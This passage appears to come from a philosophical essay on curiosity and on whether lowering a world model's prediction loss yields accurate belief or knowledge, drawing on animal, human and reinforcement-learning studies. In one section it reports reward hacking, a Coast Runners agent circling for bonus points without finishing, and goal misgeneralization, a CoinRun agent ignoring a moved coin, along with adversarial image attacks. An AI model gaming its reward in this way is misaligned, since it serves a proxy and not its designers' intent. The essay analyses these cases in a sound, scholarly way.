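Looking is an imperfect guide to what a creature will make an effort to see, though, because children and monkeys often stare at something unexpected without then searching for it sensibly. So in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game with no food or juice to win. When a monkey pressed one of two buttons, a puppet popped up from behind a hedge. One button made it appear in nearly the same place each time. Another made its position vary moderately around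 a point that moved every five presses. In a second experiment, a third button made it appear at random anywhere along the hedge.

The monkeys preferred some colours and sides of the screen, so the researchers compared their choices with choices in a version of the game without the puppet. With the puppet, the estimated chance of choosing the moderate button rose from 47.5% to 57.1% when the alternative was the predictable button, and from 46.4% to 59.9% when it was the random one. In the first experiment, the monkeys also took about half as long to press the moderate button again as to press the predictable one again.

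These are small effects in few animals, eight in the first experiment and five in the second. When the researchers looked only at the first experiment's sessions with the puppet, they couldn't rule out that the monkeys had no preference. Besides its amount of noise, the moderate button differed from the others in having a centre that moved. A monkey could keep learning where the puppet now tended to appear, which is a reason to return that neither of the other buttons offered. We therefore can't tell whether the monkeys liked moderate noise or liked having something to learn.

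### Do people follow their own progress?

Researchers can separate a taste for difficulty from a taste for improvement only by tracking how well people do as they learn. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues did this with 382 people online in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021). On each turn, a participant saw a cartoon monster from one of four families, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In the second, they differed in two features, but only one mattered. In the third, the food depended on both features together. In the fourth, the food was random each time, so there was nothing to learn. Everyone made 15 compulsory guesses about each family and then 250 more, choosing the family each time.

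The researchers asked 196 of the participants to learn as much as they could about all four families and told them to expect a test. They let the other 186 choose as they liked. The group expecting a test made 36.9% of its guesses on the random family, well above the 25% expected if people had no preference. The free group made 23.4% of its guesses on that family. So people who were trying to learn favored the random family, presumably because they mistook it for a difficult one, while people who chose freely did not.

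The free group wasn't especially drawn to learning either. It made 33.0% of its guesses on the easiest family, more than on any other. They got a dollar for finishing the session, whatever their score, and some may not have been curious at all. Even so, 52 of the 186 mastered all three learnable families without being asked, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test.

Ten and colleagues then tried to predict each person's choices by giving every family an attractiveness score:

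U = w<sub>PC</sub> × PC + w<sub>LP</sub> × LP

PC is how often the person was right in her last 15 guesses about the family, and LP is how much her success changed between the earlier and later parts of those 15. The weights w show how strongly each quantity influenced her. For more than 70% of participants, this formula did better than formulas with only one of these quantities, even after a penalty for its extra weight. People's choices therefore depended on both the level of their performance and changes in it.

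That is weaker than saying that people seek progress. On a normalised scale, the average weight on LP was only 0.08 in the free group and 0.06 in the other, with standard deviations above 0.6. Many people must have had negative weights, meaning they tended to leave families where their scores were changing. LP is also a rough measure over only 15 guesses. If we split them into seven and eight, a person's success rate on the random family will differ between the two parts by about 20 percentage points on average, purely by chance.

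People who followed learning progress learned more. Ten and colleagues compared participants whose choices depended mainly on learning progress with participants who mainly sought out families they got wrong. In the first group, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% in the second. The second group turned increasingly to the random family after about 80 guesses. Following progress probably helped by steering people away from this family, which they couldn't learn. But the researchers grouped people by the choices they had made, and quick learners have more progress to follow, so part of the difference may be due to ability.

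Other studies also give mixed results. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people explore environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. People were more likely to stay while they were making more progress, and both expected progress and how new a place looked influenced where they went next. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search space* (2014), people who could choose their own games generally moved from easier to harder ones, but they also tried the hardest games when these were far beyond them. Trying an impossible game once or twice needn't be a mistake, since a person can learn how hard it is even if she never gets better at it.

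Researchers also disagree about what counts as progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that Poli's formula may not be the best guide to exploration and propose using the size of the change in performance, so that a fall would attract the learner as much as an equal rise. This could be useful, since a sudden drop in performance may mean that the world has changed and there is something new to learn. But a learner who follows drops as well as gains isn't simply seeking improvement, and Chartouny and colleagues say that new experiments are needed to distinguish between the interpretations.

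### Satisfaction by degrees

Young rats in a new maze run up and down the corridors and sniff in the corners, and their urge to explore fades gradually as the maze becomes familiar. In *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, Carruthers uses this to argue against Whitcomb's view that the content of curiosity is a question, which Carruthers once believed himself. A simple question, he says, is either answered or not. If the rat's curiosity had the content *what is near here*, sniffing the first corner would answer the question, and the rat should stop exploring then instead of gradually losing interest.

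Carruthers considers the reply that a question can be partly answered, depending on what the asker means by it. If a visitor who is ready for lunch asks a local friend what is nearby, "a church" is no answer, one café is part of an answer, and a complete answer would mention every place she might want to eat. But he says this could apply to the rat only if it wondered something like which main landmarks it will need to find its way later. He doubts that rats, let alone bees, have such complicated thoughts.

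Those who think curiosity aims at answers to questions can explain this more simply by saying that the rat has many small questions. It may wonder what is round this corner, then what is in that hole, and each question gets a complete answer. The rat explores less as fewer corners remain. This explanation works well for mazes, but less well for an infant who keeps turning the same toy over in her hands and gradually becomes familiar with it. In her case, it seems more natural to say that her curiosity weakens as she understands the toy better.

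In Carruthers's own theory, an animal can be curious without representing a question or its own knowledge. Suppose a chimpanzee hears the dominant male threaten an adolescent. She immediately expects the dominant male to win and takes no further notice. If she hears the second-ranking male threaten the dominant one, she can't settle on a prediction, and her brain produces a signal of ignorance. On his account, this signal directly triggers ways of investigating, such as looking, approaching or sniffing, and makes them seem attractive. What the animal learns then weakens the signal, which rewards it for investigating. Children can learn to ask questions aloud in the same way, because asking gets them answers. The signal and the urge to investigate can both vary in strength, so curiosity can fade gradually.

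The theory could also explain why people look at things they expect to find horrible, such as the aftermath of a car crash. The urge to look may be so strong that resisting it is unpleasant, like resisting the urge to scratch, and people may also expect to learn a lot from something so bad. Either reason could help explain the shock pens. Nagel doubts that earlier versions of Carruthers's theory account for animals that go looking for surprises. Hungry rats that return to a cage with fresh bedding will explore the bedding before they touch food in plain view, though they have not yet found anything unexpected in it. Carruthers can answer that unexplored bedding is enough to produce a signal of ignorance, but he then needs to explain why some unknown things produce a strong signal and others hardly any.

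If Carruthers is right, natural curiosity is more like a learning-progress bonus than a prediction-error bonus, because the reward comes when ignorance falls. An animal in front of the random screen might feel an urge to watch, but watching would never reduce its ignorance, so it would get no reward and the urge should weaken.

However, the signal of ignorance fades when a creature settles on an answer, whether or not the answer is right. A cat that mistakes a new toy for a mouse stops treating it as unknown, and a quiz player who is sure of a wrong answer doesn't wonder about it. Nagel raises a related worry about Carruthers's earlier claim that the function of curiosity is to produce beliefs that answer the creature's question. False beliefs can also answer a question, and an animal that merely became more decisive might be worse off. She allows that natural selection may have given animals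 ways of investigating that usually lead to the truth. That would explain why the signal is useful even though it occasionally fades when the animal is wrong.

This limits what we can learn from any of these experiments about what curiosity aims at. If some of Kang's participants had got their trivia answers from a source like Marta's botched encyclopaedia, and trusted it, we would expect them to stop wondering when everyone else did and to give the same ratings. The knowledge view and the true-belief view differ on whether those participants got what they wanted, and we couldn't tell which view was right from their behaviour or their ratings.

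## Whether lower prediction loss means more accurate belief

A curious person's behaviour doesn't show whether the answer she has settled on is true. A world model is easier to check, because its forecasts can be compared with the readings that follow. If true belief satisfies curiosity, an engineer who lowers the model's prediction loss seems to give it what curious people want.

### Belief by degrees

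Confidence comes in degrees, although Goldman and Foley wrote as if a person either believes something or doesn't. It seems better to be 90% confident of a truth than 60%. A *scoring rule* measures this by setting a penalty for each degree of confidence, depending on what turned out to be true. Surprisal is one such rule, usually called *log loss* when used as a loss. Another is the Brier score, which squares the gap between a person's confidence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false).

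Squaring the gap gives people a reason to report their actual confidence. Suppose someone is 70% confident that a bent coin will land heads. If the penalty were just the gap, then by reporting a confidence of q she would expect a penalty of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which equals 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest when q is 1, so she would do best to claim a certainty she doesn't have. With the Brier score she expects 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest when q is 0.7. A rule is *strictly proper* if people always expect a lower penalty from reporting their actual probabilities than from reporting anything else. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper.

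Some philosophers have built a theory of rational belief on such rules. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and also 60% confident that it won't, which breaks the laws of probability. Her Brier penalties add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains. If she lowered both figures to 50%, they would add up to 0.50 either way, so she could get closer to the truth without learning anything about rain. In "A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism" (1998), James Joyce proved that, for a broad class of penalties, anyone whose degrees of confidence break the laws of probability could lower their total penalty in the same way, whatever happens. Richard Pettigrew defends further rules of rational belief by the same method in *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016), and holds that accuracy is the only thing that fundamentally makes a belief good. This approach is called *accuracy-first epistemology*,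 and it applies veritism to degrees of belief.

There is a good case for treating model improvement as a graded version of the aim of true belief. Many world models output probabilities, and training lowers a strictly proper penalty on them. An accuracy-first philosopher who wanted to build a machine with good beliefs might well train it to lower the same penalty.

### What the loss is made of

Suppose p(x) is the true probability of each outcome x, and q(x) is the probability the model gives it. The loss when x happens is −ln q(x), which we can split in two:

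−ln q(x) = −ln p(x) + ln [ p(x) / q(x) ]

To get the average loss, we multiply each side by p(x) and add up over the outcomes:

average loss = −Σ<sub>x</sub> p(x) ln p(x) + Σ<sub>x</sub> p(x) ln [ p(x) / q(x) ]

The first sum is the entropy of the outcome, or irreducible noise. It doesn't contain q, so changing the model can't affect it. The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the true probabilities and the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. If the coin, the lever or the greenhouse doesn't change and the average loss falls, the divergence must have fallen by the same amount.

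For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the starting loss of 0.693 consists of 0.611 of noise and 0.082 of divergence. The divergence shrinks to zero as the forecast approaches 70%. If the forecast overshoots to 90%, the loss rises to 0.765, so on this measure a forecast that favours the correct side far too strongly is worse than one that favours neither side.

This improvement holds only on average. Moving the forecast from 50% to 70% makes it less accurate on every toss that lands tails, but the gains on heads outweigh this.

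A perfect score on the next toss also doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs about the coin. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a model divides its confidence equally between two hypotheses, that the coin always lands heads and that it lands heads 40% of the time. The model's forecast for the first toss is 70%, halfway between the two, so its divergence is zero although both hypotheses are false. After one head, the model shifts towards the first hypothesis and forecasts heads at about 83%, which is too high. To catch errors like this, an engineer has to score forecasts over long sequences of outcomes, and the sequence that exposes them might still never occur.

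### The leaf and the wall

The argument so far applies to an agent that keeps forecasting the same things, but a curious agent moves between situations. Its overall loss is its average loss across those situations, weighted by how often it visits each one. That average can fall because the model has learned something or because the agent now spends more time in situations that are easier to predict.

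Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, imagine a robot that tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind, then turns to a white wall and tries to predict whether its colour will change. Its errors drop sharply, but it has learned nothing about leaves or walls. They call it "nonsense" to measure learning by comparing errors in one period with those in an earlier one. According to Kaplan and Oudeyer's *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation*, a robot rewarded for such drops would typically alternate between jumping randomly against walls, where it can predict very little, and keeping completely still, where it can predict almost everything.

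One fix is to compare errors only between similar situations, since a robot in a continuous, noisy world never meets exactly the same situation twice. The robot's designers have to decide how similar the situations must be. If they set a strict standard, a fast learner almost immediately has no more progress to make. In Kaplan and Oudeyer's example, a robot squashes a toy on the floor to hear the noise, soon learns to predict it, and never tries squashing the toy on the sofa.

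The robot in Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner's *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007) sorts situations into regions by itself. It stores every observation and starts with one region covering all situations. When a region contains too many observations, the program splits it into two regions that are more uniform, each with its own predictor and list of errors. The program measures progress within a region by comparing the average of about 25 recent errors with the same average 15 predictions earlier.

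This method has drawbacks. The robot has to store its experiences, which Oudeyer and colleagues thought manageable because three million observations of 20 numbers each, about 34 days' worth for their robot, would take up about 230 megabytes. Camera images would need far more. The robot also has to visit a region dozens of times before the averaging gives a reliable measure of progress there. And because the robot starts with a single region, its first measurements have the fault that the method is supposed to remove.

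For evaluating a model, rather than rewarding an agent, a simpler option is to test the model repeatedly on a fixed set of situations. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) does something like this for a robot whose curiosity guides it to experiences that should improve its vision. The main test measures how well the vision model reconstructs images it has never seen, taken from a separately created set. But someone has to choose those images, and the score doesn't measure how the model performs in situations that person left out.

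### Features that make prediction easy

Agents that forecast features instead of images often learn the features too, so they can lower the loss without learning anything about the world. If the feature network turns every image into the same list of numbers, the world model can forecast that list perfectly. Halving every feature and its forecast also cuts the squared error to a quarter.

The action-based features that Pathak and colleagues used guard against this. Constant features would make it impossible to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it, and their training penalizes wrong inferences about the action with four times the weight it gives to bad forecasts. But features that leave out irrelevant leaves may also leave out things that matter. A passing cloud slows the plants' growth but is no help in inferring whether the agent has just moved a pot, so the world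 model could have a very low loss and contain nothing about clouds.

Burda and colleagues say that good features should be compact, keep all the important information, and stay the same during training. None of the four kinds they compared is sure to do all three. Raw pixels keep all the information and never change, but they are so hard to forecast that agents using them did badly in every game in the comparison. Features from an untrained random network are stable but may lose something important. Learned features change during training, so an earlier loss and a later one are penalties for forecasting different things, and a fall between them may not mean that the forecasts have become more accurate.

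### Memory and unseen cases

A model with enough capacity can store its training data. Suppose it trains on a hundred numbered tosses of the bent coin and memorises the result of each one. Its training loss is then close to zero, far below 0.611, the lowest average loss any forecaster of the coin can achieve. But the memorised results don't help it predict toss 101. A training loss well below the irreducible noise is therefore a sign of memorising, but outside toy examples engineers seldom know how much noise there is.

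The usual remedy is to measure the loss on data the model wasn't trained on. Pathak and colleagues complained that researchers commonly tested agents in their training environment, and they tried their own agent on new levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The policy learned on the first level, which is set in daylight, covered an average distance of only 32 on the second, which looks like night. After further training there with the bonus alone, it reached 466, compared with 400 for a policy trained from scratch on the second level for the same amount of time. These scores measure the policy, so they are only indirect evidence about the world model, but they show how much learning can depend on the way the training environment looks.

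Holding data back for a test leaves less for training, and the test becomes less relevant as the agent moves on to places unlike those in it. A curious agent can also be tested on its own forecasts, because it makes each one before it observes the outcome and so can't have memorised that outcome. But those errors come from wherever the agent happens to be, so a fall in them may only mean that it has moved to something easier to predict, as when it turns to the wall. Testing on stored training data keeps the situations fixed but lets the model memorise them. To rule out both memorisation and a move to easier situations, an engineer needs test cases that are fixed in advance and kept out of training.

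### An average that never happens

Even a model that fully minimises squared error can make forecasts that are false if read as beliefs. Suppose a faulty vent in the greenhouse roof is either fully closed (0) or fully open (100) each morning, with equal probability. A forecast of 0 is off by 100 half the time, so its average squared error is 5,000. A forecast of 50 is always off by 50, so its squared error is 2,500, the lowest possible average. Training will therefore move the model towards 50. If we read this forecast as a belief that the vent will be half open, it is false every morning.

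We could instead read it as an estimate of the average position, and that estimate is correct. Squared error is a good penalty for estimates of averages. But someone who wonders whether the vent will be open tomorrow isn't asking about an average.

The averaging can be useful for exploration. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built an agent called Plan2Explore that has five small predictors and gets a reward when their predictions differ. The predictions differ in unfamiliar situations because the predictors started with different settings and were trained on the data in different orders. With enough data they all converge on the average outcome, even when the outcome is random, so the agent stops getting a reward for noise. At the vent, all five would come to predict 50. The agent would rightly move on, even though the vent never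 takes that position.

Sekar and colleagues show that this disagreement approximates information gain, which they write as the model's total uncertainty about the next observation minus the part due to noise. Similarly, subtracting the noise from the loss leaves the divergence. However, the agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so it has to use its predictors' disagreement to estimate how much it has left to learn. If all five predictors make the same mistake, their disagreement is zero even though their predictions still diverge from the true probabilities.

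To represent the vent properly, a model has to assign a probability to each position. A bell curve can't do this, because the best-fitting one peaks at 50. The world model in Plan2Explore can do better than its five predictors, because it draws a hidden state at random and decodes it into an image, so some draws could show an open vent and others a closed one. But calculating the exact log loss of such a model usually takes too much computation, so training lowers an upper bound on it instead. The bound can fall because the forecasts have improved or because it has moved closer to an unchanged loss.

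### Does a world model believe anything?

All these repairs concern the accuracy of forecasts, but whether a forecast is a *belief* depends on what it does in the agent. On a common view in philosophy, beliefs and desires together guide action. If Marta believes that the watering can is in the shed and wants to water her sunflower, she goes to the shed.

The world model in Pathak and colleagues' agent doesn't guide action in this way. It belongs to a separate module that computes the bonus. The policy processes images with its own network and receives the bonus from that module, but no forecasts. Pathak and colleagues contrast their design with earlier work that used similar models to plan actions. After training, deleting the world model would not change how the agent moves through the maze.

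The requirement that beliefs guide action allows for beliefs that a person never has reason to use. Marta may believe that a distant galaxy is spiral and never act on it, but she would use the belief if she had a reason to, for example in a quiz. The forecasts in the 2017 agent can't reach the policy, whatever the agent is rewarded for. If that agent has beliefs about the maze, they are more likely to be in the policy, which has its own memory, and the world model's loss doesn't measure how accurate those beliefs are.

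*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, supports a similar requirement. It proposes four conditions for treating something inside a language model as a belief. The representation should be accurate, coherent with the model's other representations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. The 2017 world model might meet the first condition in a well-explored maze, but it fails the last. Nagel attributes mental states to reinforcement-learning agents for simplicity, and says sceptical readers can treat the agents as models of creatures with minds. Even on the sceptical reading, the 2017 agent is a poor model of a believer if we look for its beliefs in its world model.

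Plan2Explore is a better candidate because its forecasts shape what it does. Sekar and colleagues object that the 2017 agent gets its reward only after it has reached a place, and so learns to return to places that are no longer new. Their agent uses its world model to predict what would follow from various actions, and trains its policy on these predicted sequences to seek out observations that are expected to be new.

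After exploring without any task, the agent receives a reward function for a task such as standing, walking or flipping, and learns the task inside the same world model, with little or no further practice outside it. Across 20 simulated control tasks, it did better than earlier agents that explored without rewards and came close to one that had received the task's rewards throughout. This is indirect evidence that its forecasts are accurate, because a policy that practises only in imagination will fail if the imagined results are badly wrong. The result also matters for whether the forecasts are beliefs, because the agent uses one set of forecasts for many goals, just as Marta can use her belief about the shed to fetch the watering can or to avoid the spiders there.

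Later agents depend on their world models even more. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned to obtain diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from recorded experience alone, by practising inside its world model. If the model had wrongly forecast that a wooden pickaxe could mine diamonds, the policy would have learned to try it. A false belief misleads a person in much the same way. The finished policy doesn't have to consult a forecast at every step, but people also act from habits that their beliefs have shaped. But the older arrangement persists in *Learning to See through Action*, where the world model supplies a curiosity signal that steers the robot towards useful data.

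### When lower loss is enough

A lower loss means a more accurate forecast if the model faces the same situations in the same proportions as before, forecasts the same features of them, and gives probabilities scored by a strictly proper rule. The test cases must also be new to the model, and numerous enough that luck doesn't explain the improvement. For the forecast to count as a belief, the agent must also be able to use it in deciding what to do. The 2017 agent can't do this. Because the features it forecasts change and its loss measures squared error, a lower loss may not even mean that its forecasts are more accurate. An agent that plans with a probabilistic world model, and whose engineers test the model on fixed, unseen cases, could meet all these conditions.

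Even then, the model can improve on average while getting worse on some questions. Suppose nine in ten of the greenhouse agent's forecasts are about the day and the rest are about the night, and both kinds have a divergence of 0.10. If training lowers the daytime figure to 0.02 and raises the night-time figure to 0.50, the average falls from 0.10 to 0.068. The model is now more accurate overall but much less accurate about nights. An engineer may find this a good trade-off, but better forecasts about the day don't help a person who wonders what her plants do after dark to answer that particular question.

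## Whether a model that predicts better comes to know

Marta guessed correctly, but by luck, that her sunflower's material came from the air. A world model's forecasts could also be right by luck, and if only knowledge satisfies curiosity, they would fall short of what a curious person wants. Nagel argues that such forecasts are unlikely to stay right by luck, because an agent that keeps learning from varied experience tends to lose whatever it got right by accident.

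### How learning could remove luck

Nagel's main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In her simplified description, the program gives each available move a *value*, an estimate of the reward it will eventually lead to. When a game turns out better or worse than the estimate, training moves the estimate towards the result.

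At first the values are random. Suppose the program rates a bad move highly, plays it, and wins because its opponent blunders. The win seems to confirm the rating, but in later games opponents reply slightly differently, the move loses, and its value falls. After millions of varied games, a move generally keeps a high value only if it tends to lead to a win.

Nagel concludes that in many positions, especially late in a game, AlphaZero knows which move is best. One reason is that its ranking is *safe*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa hold that a person knows something only if she could not easily have believed it falsely. Marta's guess fails this test because she could easily have guessed soil. AlphaZero's ranking passes it if the top-ranked move is best in the current position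 and in every "close" one.

Nagel's other reason is that AlphaZero ranks the move first because the move is best. If another move had been better, training would have changed the ranking. She therefore calls the ranking a *factive mental state*. It is factive because its truth explains why it exists, and mental because it guides the program's choice.

Nagel extends the argument to world models. An agent that plans with a false model will take actions that fail, and the failures will correct the model. She allows that a model contains plenty of misconceptions early in training, but she claims that knowledge is the "natural endpoint" of reinforcement learning, the state towards which the agent's representations should converge.

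On this account, surprise is a sign that an agent is gaining knowledge. Nagel compares surprise to thirst. Neurons in the forebrain detect changes in ion concentrations and make an animal want to drink, but the function of thirst is to keep the whole body's fluids in balance. Similarly, surprise is a signal whose function is to help the agent gain knowledge. It can fail to do so, just as some diseases disrupt thirst. An illusion, for example, may surprise an animal and leave it with a false belief.

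AlphaZero has no curiosity bonus, so the example suggests that an agent can gain knowledge without being curious. Nagel thinks curiosity speeds up learning where rewards are rare. By one estimate she cites, an agent acting at random in *Montezuma's Revenge* would reach the first reward about once in 500,000 attempts. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, also had no curiosity bonus, and it scored no points in that game after a million rounds of training.

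A prediction-error bonus complicates the argument, however, because it rewards false forecasts instead of penalising them. Only the separate training that lowers the loss then pushes the model towards the truth.

### Which kind of surprise marks a gain in knowledge

If Nagel meant surprisal, the screen of random digits would provide endless surprise and no knowledge, so her argument needs a different measure.

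Nagel calls static unsurprising because it violates no expectations. We could make this precise by subtracting the model's expected surprisal from the surprisal of the actual outcome. At the screen the difference is always zero, because both are 0.693. But the difference is also zero on the first pull of the lever, when the model gives both outcomes 50%. Neither outcome would violate an expectation, yet the model learns something from the pull. A measure of violated expectations would therefore miss some of the learning that Nagel wants surprise to mark.

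She also uses the word in different ways. When she discusses agents that get stuck flipping coins or changing channels, she calls the results "mildly surprising". But someone who thinks a coin is fair has no more reason to expect heads than to expect a particular frame of static.

Information gain fits her argument better. It is zero at a screen the model already represents as fair, and large at the lever. It also fits her explanation of why people click shock pens but don't spend their days flipping coins. Clicking a pen teaches you something about a lasting object and so changes what you expect from it later, whereas another toss of a coin you believe to be fair doesn't change what you expect from the coin.

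However, information gain measures how far the model's beliefs move, even when they move away from the truth. The earlier model gave equal probability to a coin's landing heads 70% of the time and its landing tails 70% of the time. If the coin in fact favours heads, a first toss of heads raises the model's confidence in the correct hypothesis from 50% to 70%, while tails lowers it to 30%. The information gain is 0.082 either way, although tails, which comes up three times in ten, misleads the model.

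Over many tosses the heads outweigh the tails, and the model becomes practically certain of the right hypothesis. Nagel can therefore say that surprise usually marks progress towards knowledge, as long as the agent keeps observing and one of its hypotheses is true. But her argument depends on a long course of training, and a surprised agent hasn't necessarily gained any knowledge yet.

### Luck that training leaves in place

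*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, describes a case that tests this. The researchers trained an agent on *CoinRun*, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The training levels had many layouts, but the coin was always at the far end. The agent became good at getting it. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

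The agent had learned to rely on a misleading cue. Layouts varied during training, so a sequence of jumps that happened to work in one level would fail in the next. But the coin's position never varied, so relying on it kept working by luck. The agent was like someone who tells the time by a clock that stopped at noon, but only ever looks at it at noon and so never discovers her mistake.

Whether the *CoinRun* agent knew, during training, that running to the end was the best thing to do depends on which situations count as close. Nagel defines a close state as any state the program lumps together with the current one. The agent apparently lumped together levels with the coin at the end and levels with the coin elsewhere, and its preferred action was wrong in the latter. By her definition, then, it didn't know what to do even while it was succeeding. That seems right, but it is awkward for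 the claim that knowledge is the natural endpoint, because more training on the same levels would never have led to knowledge.

Nagel could instead count only states that the agent is likely to encounter. The agent would then have known what to do in training and lost that knowledge when the researchers moved the coin. This saves the endpoint claim but weakens it. "Knowledge" now means only that the agent's success isn't lucky *given its training conditions*, and by that standard the person with the stopped clock also knows that it is noon.

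Nagel's definition also has an odd result for an agent that memorises every position separately. Because the agent doesn't group positions together, any correct ranking it has counts as safe, even a random one. A random ranking fails her other requirement, that it exist because it is true, so Nagel can exclude this case. But that requirement won't exclude the *CoinRun* agent's preference for the far end, which survived training because the coin was there.

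Nagel has a good reply about what happens when conditions change. If a dog has learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome and the meat stops coming, it soon stops salivating. An agent that kept learning after the coin had moved would also stop getting rewards for its old habit. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably if they placed it at random in even a small percentage of the training levels. So varied experience removes luck, but only if someone varies the right thing, in this case the coin's position.

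A curiosity bonus helps with this only up to a point. It can send an agent into parts of a level it would otherwise never visit, but not into levels the designers left out. Similarly, the greenhouse agent can try every pot in every corner during July and still find out nothing about frost.

Buckner's *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021) describes an image-recognition network that labelled a photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence, then a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after researchers made changes too small for people to see. Whether the first answer was safe depends on how easily such an altered picture could have come up. In a zoo where nobody is trying to fool the network, it would hardly ever come up, because the researchers chose their changes specifically to cause the error. Such an error could happen more easily on a public road, where someone can put a sticker on a stop sign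 and make an automated car read it as a speed limit. Similarly, the tourist's belief that she is looking at a real barn is unsafe only because there are fakes nearby.

In another of Buckner's examples, an agent playing the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* learned to turn in tight circles to collect bonus items and never finished the race. The agent was right that circling would bring it points, so this wasn't the same kind of mistake, though it looks like one. By Nagel's account, the agent may well have known how to score. It didn't learn to win the race because its reward came from the score.

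### What the bonus is for

According to Nagel, the function of animal curiosity is to help animals gain knowledge faster. But engineers have often added a curiosity bonus because it helped an agent score points in a game, so one might conclude that the bonus's function is to raise scores.

That conclusion is hasty, because natural selection doesn't favour knowledge for its own sake either. It favours whatever helps animals survive and reproduce. The function of curiosity can still be to provide knowledge, if that is how curiosity helps them, just as the function of the heart is to pump blood because pumping is how it keeps an animal alive. So we should ask how a bonus raises scores.

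Because the policy in Pathak and colleagues' 2017 agent never used the world model, better prediction helped only by making familiar corridors less rewarding, which led the policy to visit more of the maze. If anything in this agent gained knowledge, it was the policy, which learned where to go.

Plan2Explore is more like an animal in this respect. It later learns its tasks inside its world model, so the bonus does its job by improving that model. Forecasts that are accurate by luck are likely to fail on a new task, so even designers who care only about accuracy have a reason to want the model to have knowledge. Nagel similarly argues that an agent with a coincidentally true belief may happen to get a reward, whereas one with knowledge acts in a way that *tends* to get it. This is a reason to think that the function of the bonus in Plan2Explore is to produce knowledge, or at least something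 close to it.

### A lottery ticket in numbers

The problem raised by Whitcomb's lottery remains even if training involves no bad luck. Suppose a lottery has 10,000 tickets and one winner. The draw has taken place, and someone who hasn't seen the result wonders whether a particular stranger's ticket lost. She has no stake in the prize. A model given only the odds assigns a probability of 0.9999 that the ticket lost.

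If it did lose, the model's loss is −ln 0.9999, or about 0.0001. If it won, the loss is −ln 0.0001, or about 9.21. The expected loss is therefore

0.9999 × 0.0001 + 0.0001 × 9.21 ≈ 0.001

Checking the result can lower the expected loss by at most about 0.001. Finding out how a fair coin landed lowers it by 0.693, about 680 times as much. The prediction-error bonus and information gain also average 0.001 for the ticket, and a learning-progress bonus can't be higher, so an agent driven by any of them would get almost no reward for checking. With ten million tickets, the expected loss would be 0.0000017. On the knowledge view, though, whether the ticket lost remains an open question however long the odds are.

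Kang's participants were less curious when they were very confident of an answer, and few people would make even a small effort to learn what happened to a stranger's ticket. A defender of the knowledge view can accept both points, because the disagreement is about what satisfies curiosity, not how strong it is, and can still say that weak curiosity is unsatisfied until the person knows.

Suppose Marta's greenhouse has an indicator lamp for the heater, and when the lamp is lit, the heater is on 9,999 times out of 10,000. She sees the lamp lit and believes the heater is on. Her belief is as likely to be wrong as the belief that the stranger's ticket lost, so the expected loss is the same. Yet most people would say that she knows the heater is on, if it is, but that someone who has only the odds doesn't know the ticket lost. If they are right, an engineer can't tell from the loss alone which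 of a model's forecasts amount to knowledge.

The size of the reward also depends on what the model forecasts. If it forecasts the winning number that a newspaper will print, and each of the 10,000 numbers is equally likely, the loss is 9.21 whichever number appears. An agent with a prediction-error bonus would get this reward every week for reading the results, as if it were watching static. It learns both which ticket won and whether the stranger's ticket lost from the same printed number. Yet its average reward is 9.21 if its world model forecasts the number, and 0.001 if the model forecasts only whether the stranger's ticket wins.

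### Degrees of belief as knowledge

Moss (2018) argues that a degree of belief can itself be knowledge, which would bring knowledge and prediction closer together. For example, your 40% confidence that it is raining can be knowledge, just as a full belief can. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, illustrates her view with a lottery ticket, whose owner can know that it is very *unlikely* to win.

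On Moss's view, a model that gives the ticket a 99.99% chance of having lost may know something, and lowering its prediction loss could be a way of gaining knowledge. But the lottery player knew from the start that his ticket had very likely lost, and he still wondered whether it had. So even if the model has knowledge, the view doesn't show that it has the knowledge a curious person wants.

Moss also doesn't count every well-supported degree of belief as knowledge. Suppose 60% of the spectators at a rodeo climbed over the fence to avoid paying. The organisers are justified in being 60% confident that Elwood, one of the spectators, did so. But as MacFarlane explains her view, they don't *know* that he is 60% likely to have done it, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistics. World models face the same problem whenever they apply an average to a single case. If 60%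 of Marta's seeds sprout, a model can do fairly well by forecasting 60% for every seed. But if it ignores that one seed is badly cracked, it doesn't know that this seed has a 60% chance of sprouting. *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability* adds the requirement that the accuracy of a degree of belief must come from the agent's ability or skill.

MacFarlane's objection to Moss concerns what happens when someone learns more. A coin has landed but is still covered, and you know that it is 50% likely to have landed heads. You then look and see heads. You now seem to know that it is certain to have landed heads, and therefore not 50% likely. But nobody can know anything false, so it is hard to see how both states could have been knowledge, although you made no mistake at either time. MacFarlane's solution is that such beliefs are true or false only relative to a body of information, but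 Moss rejects relative truth.

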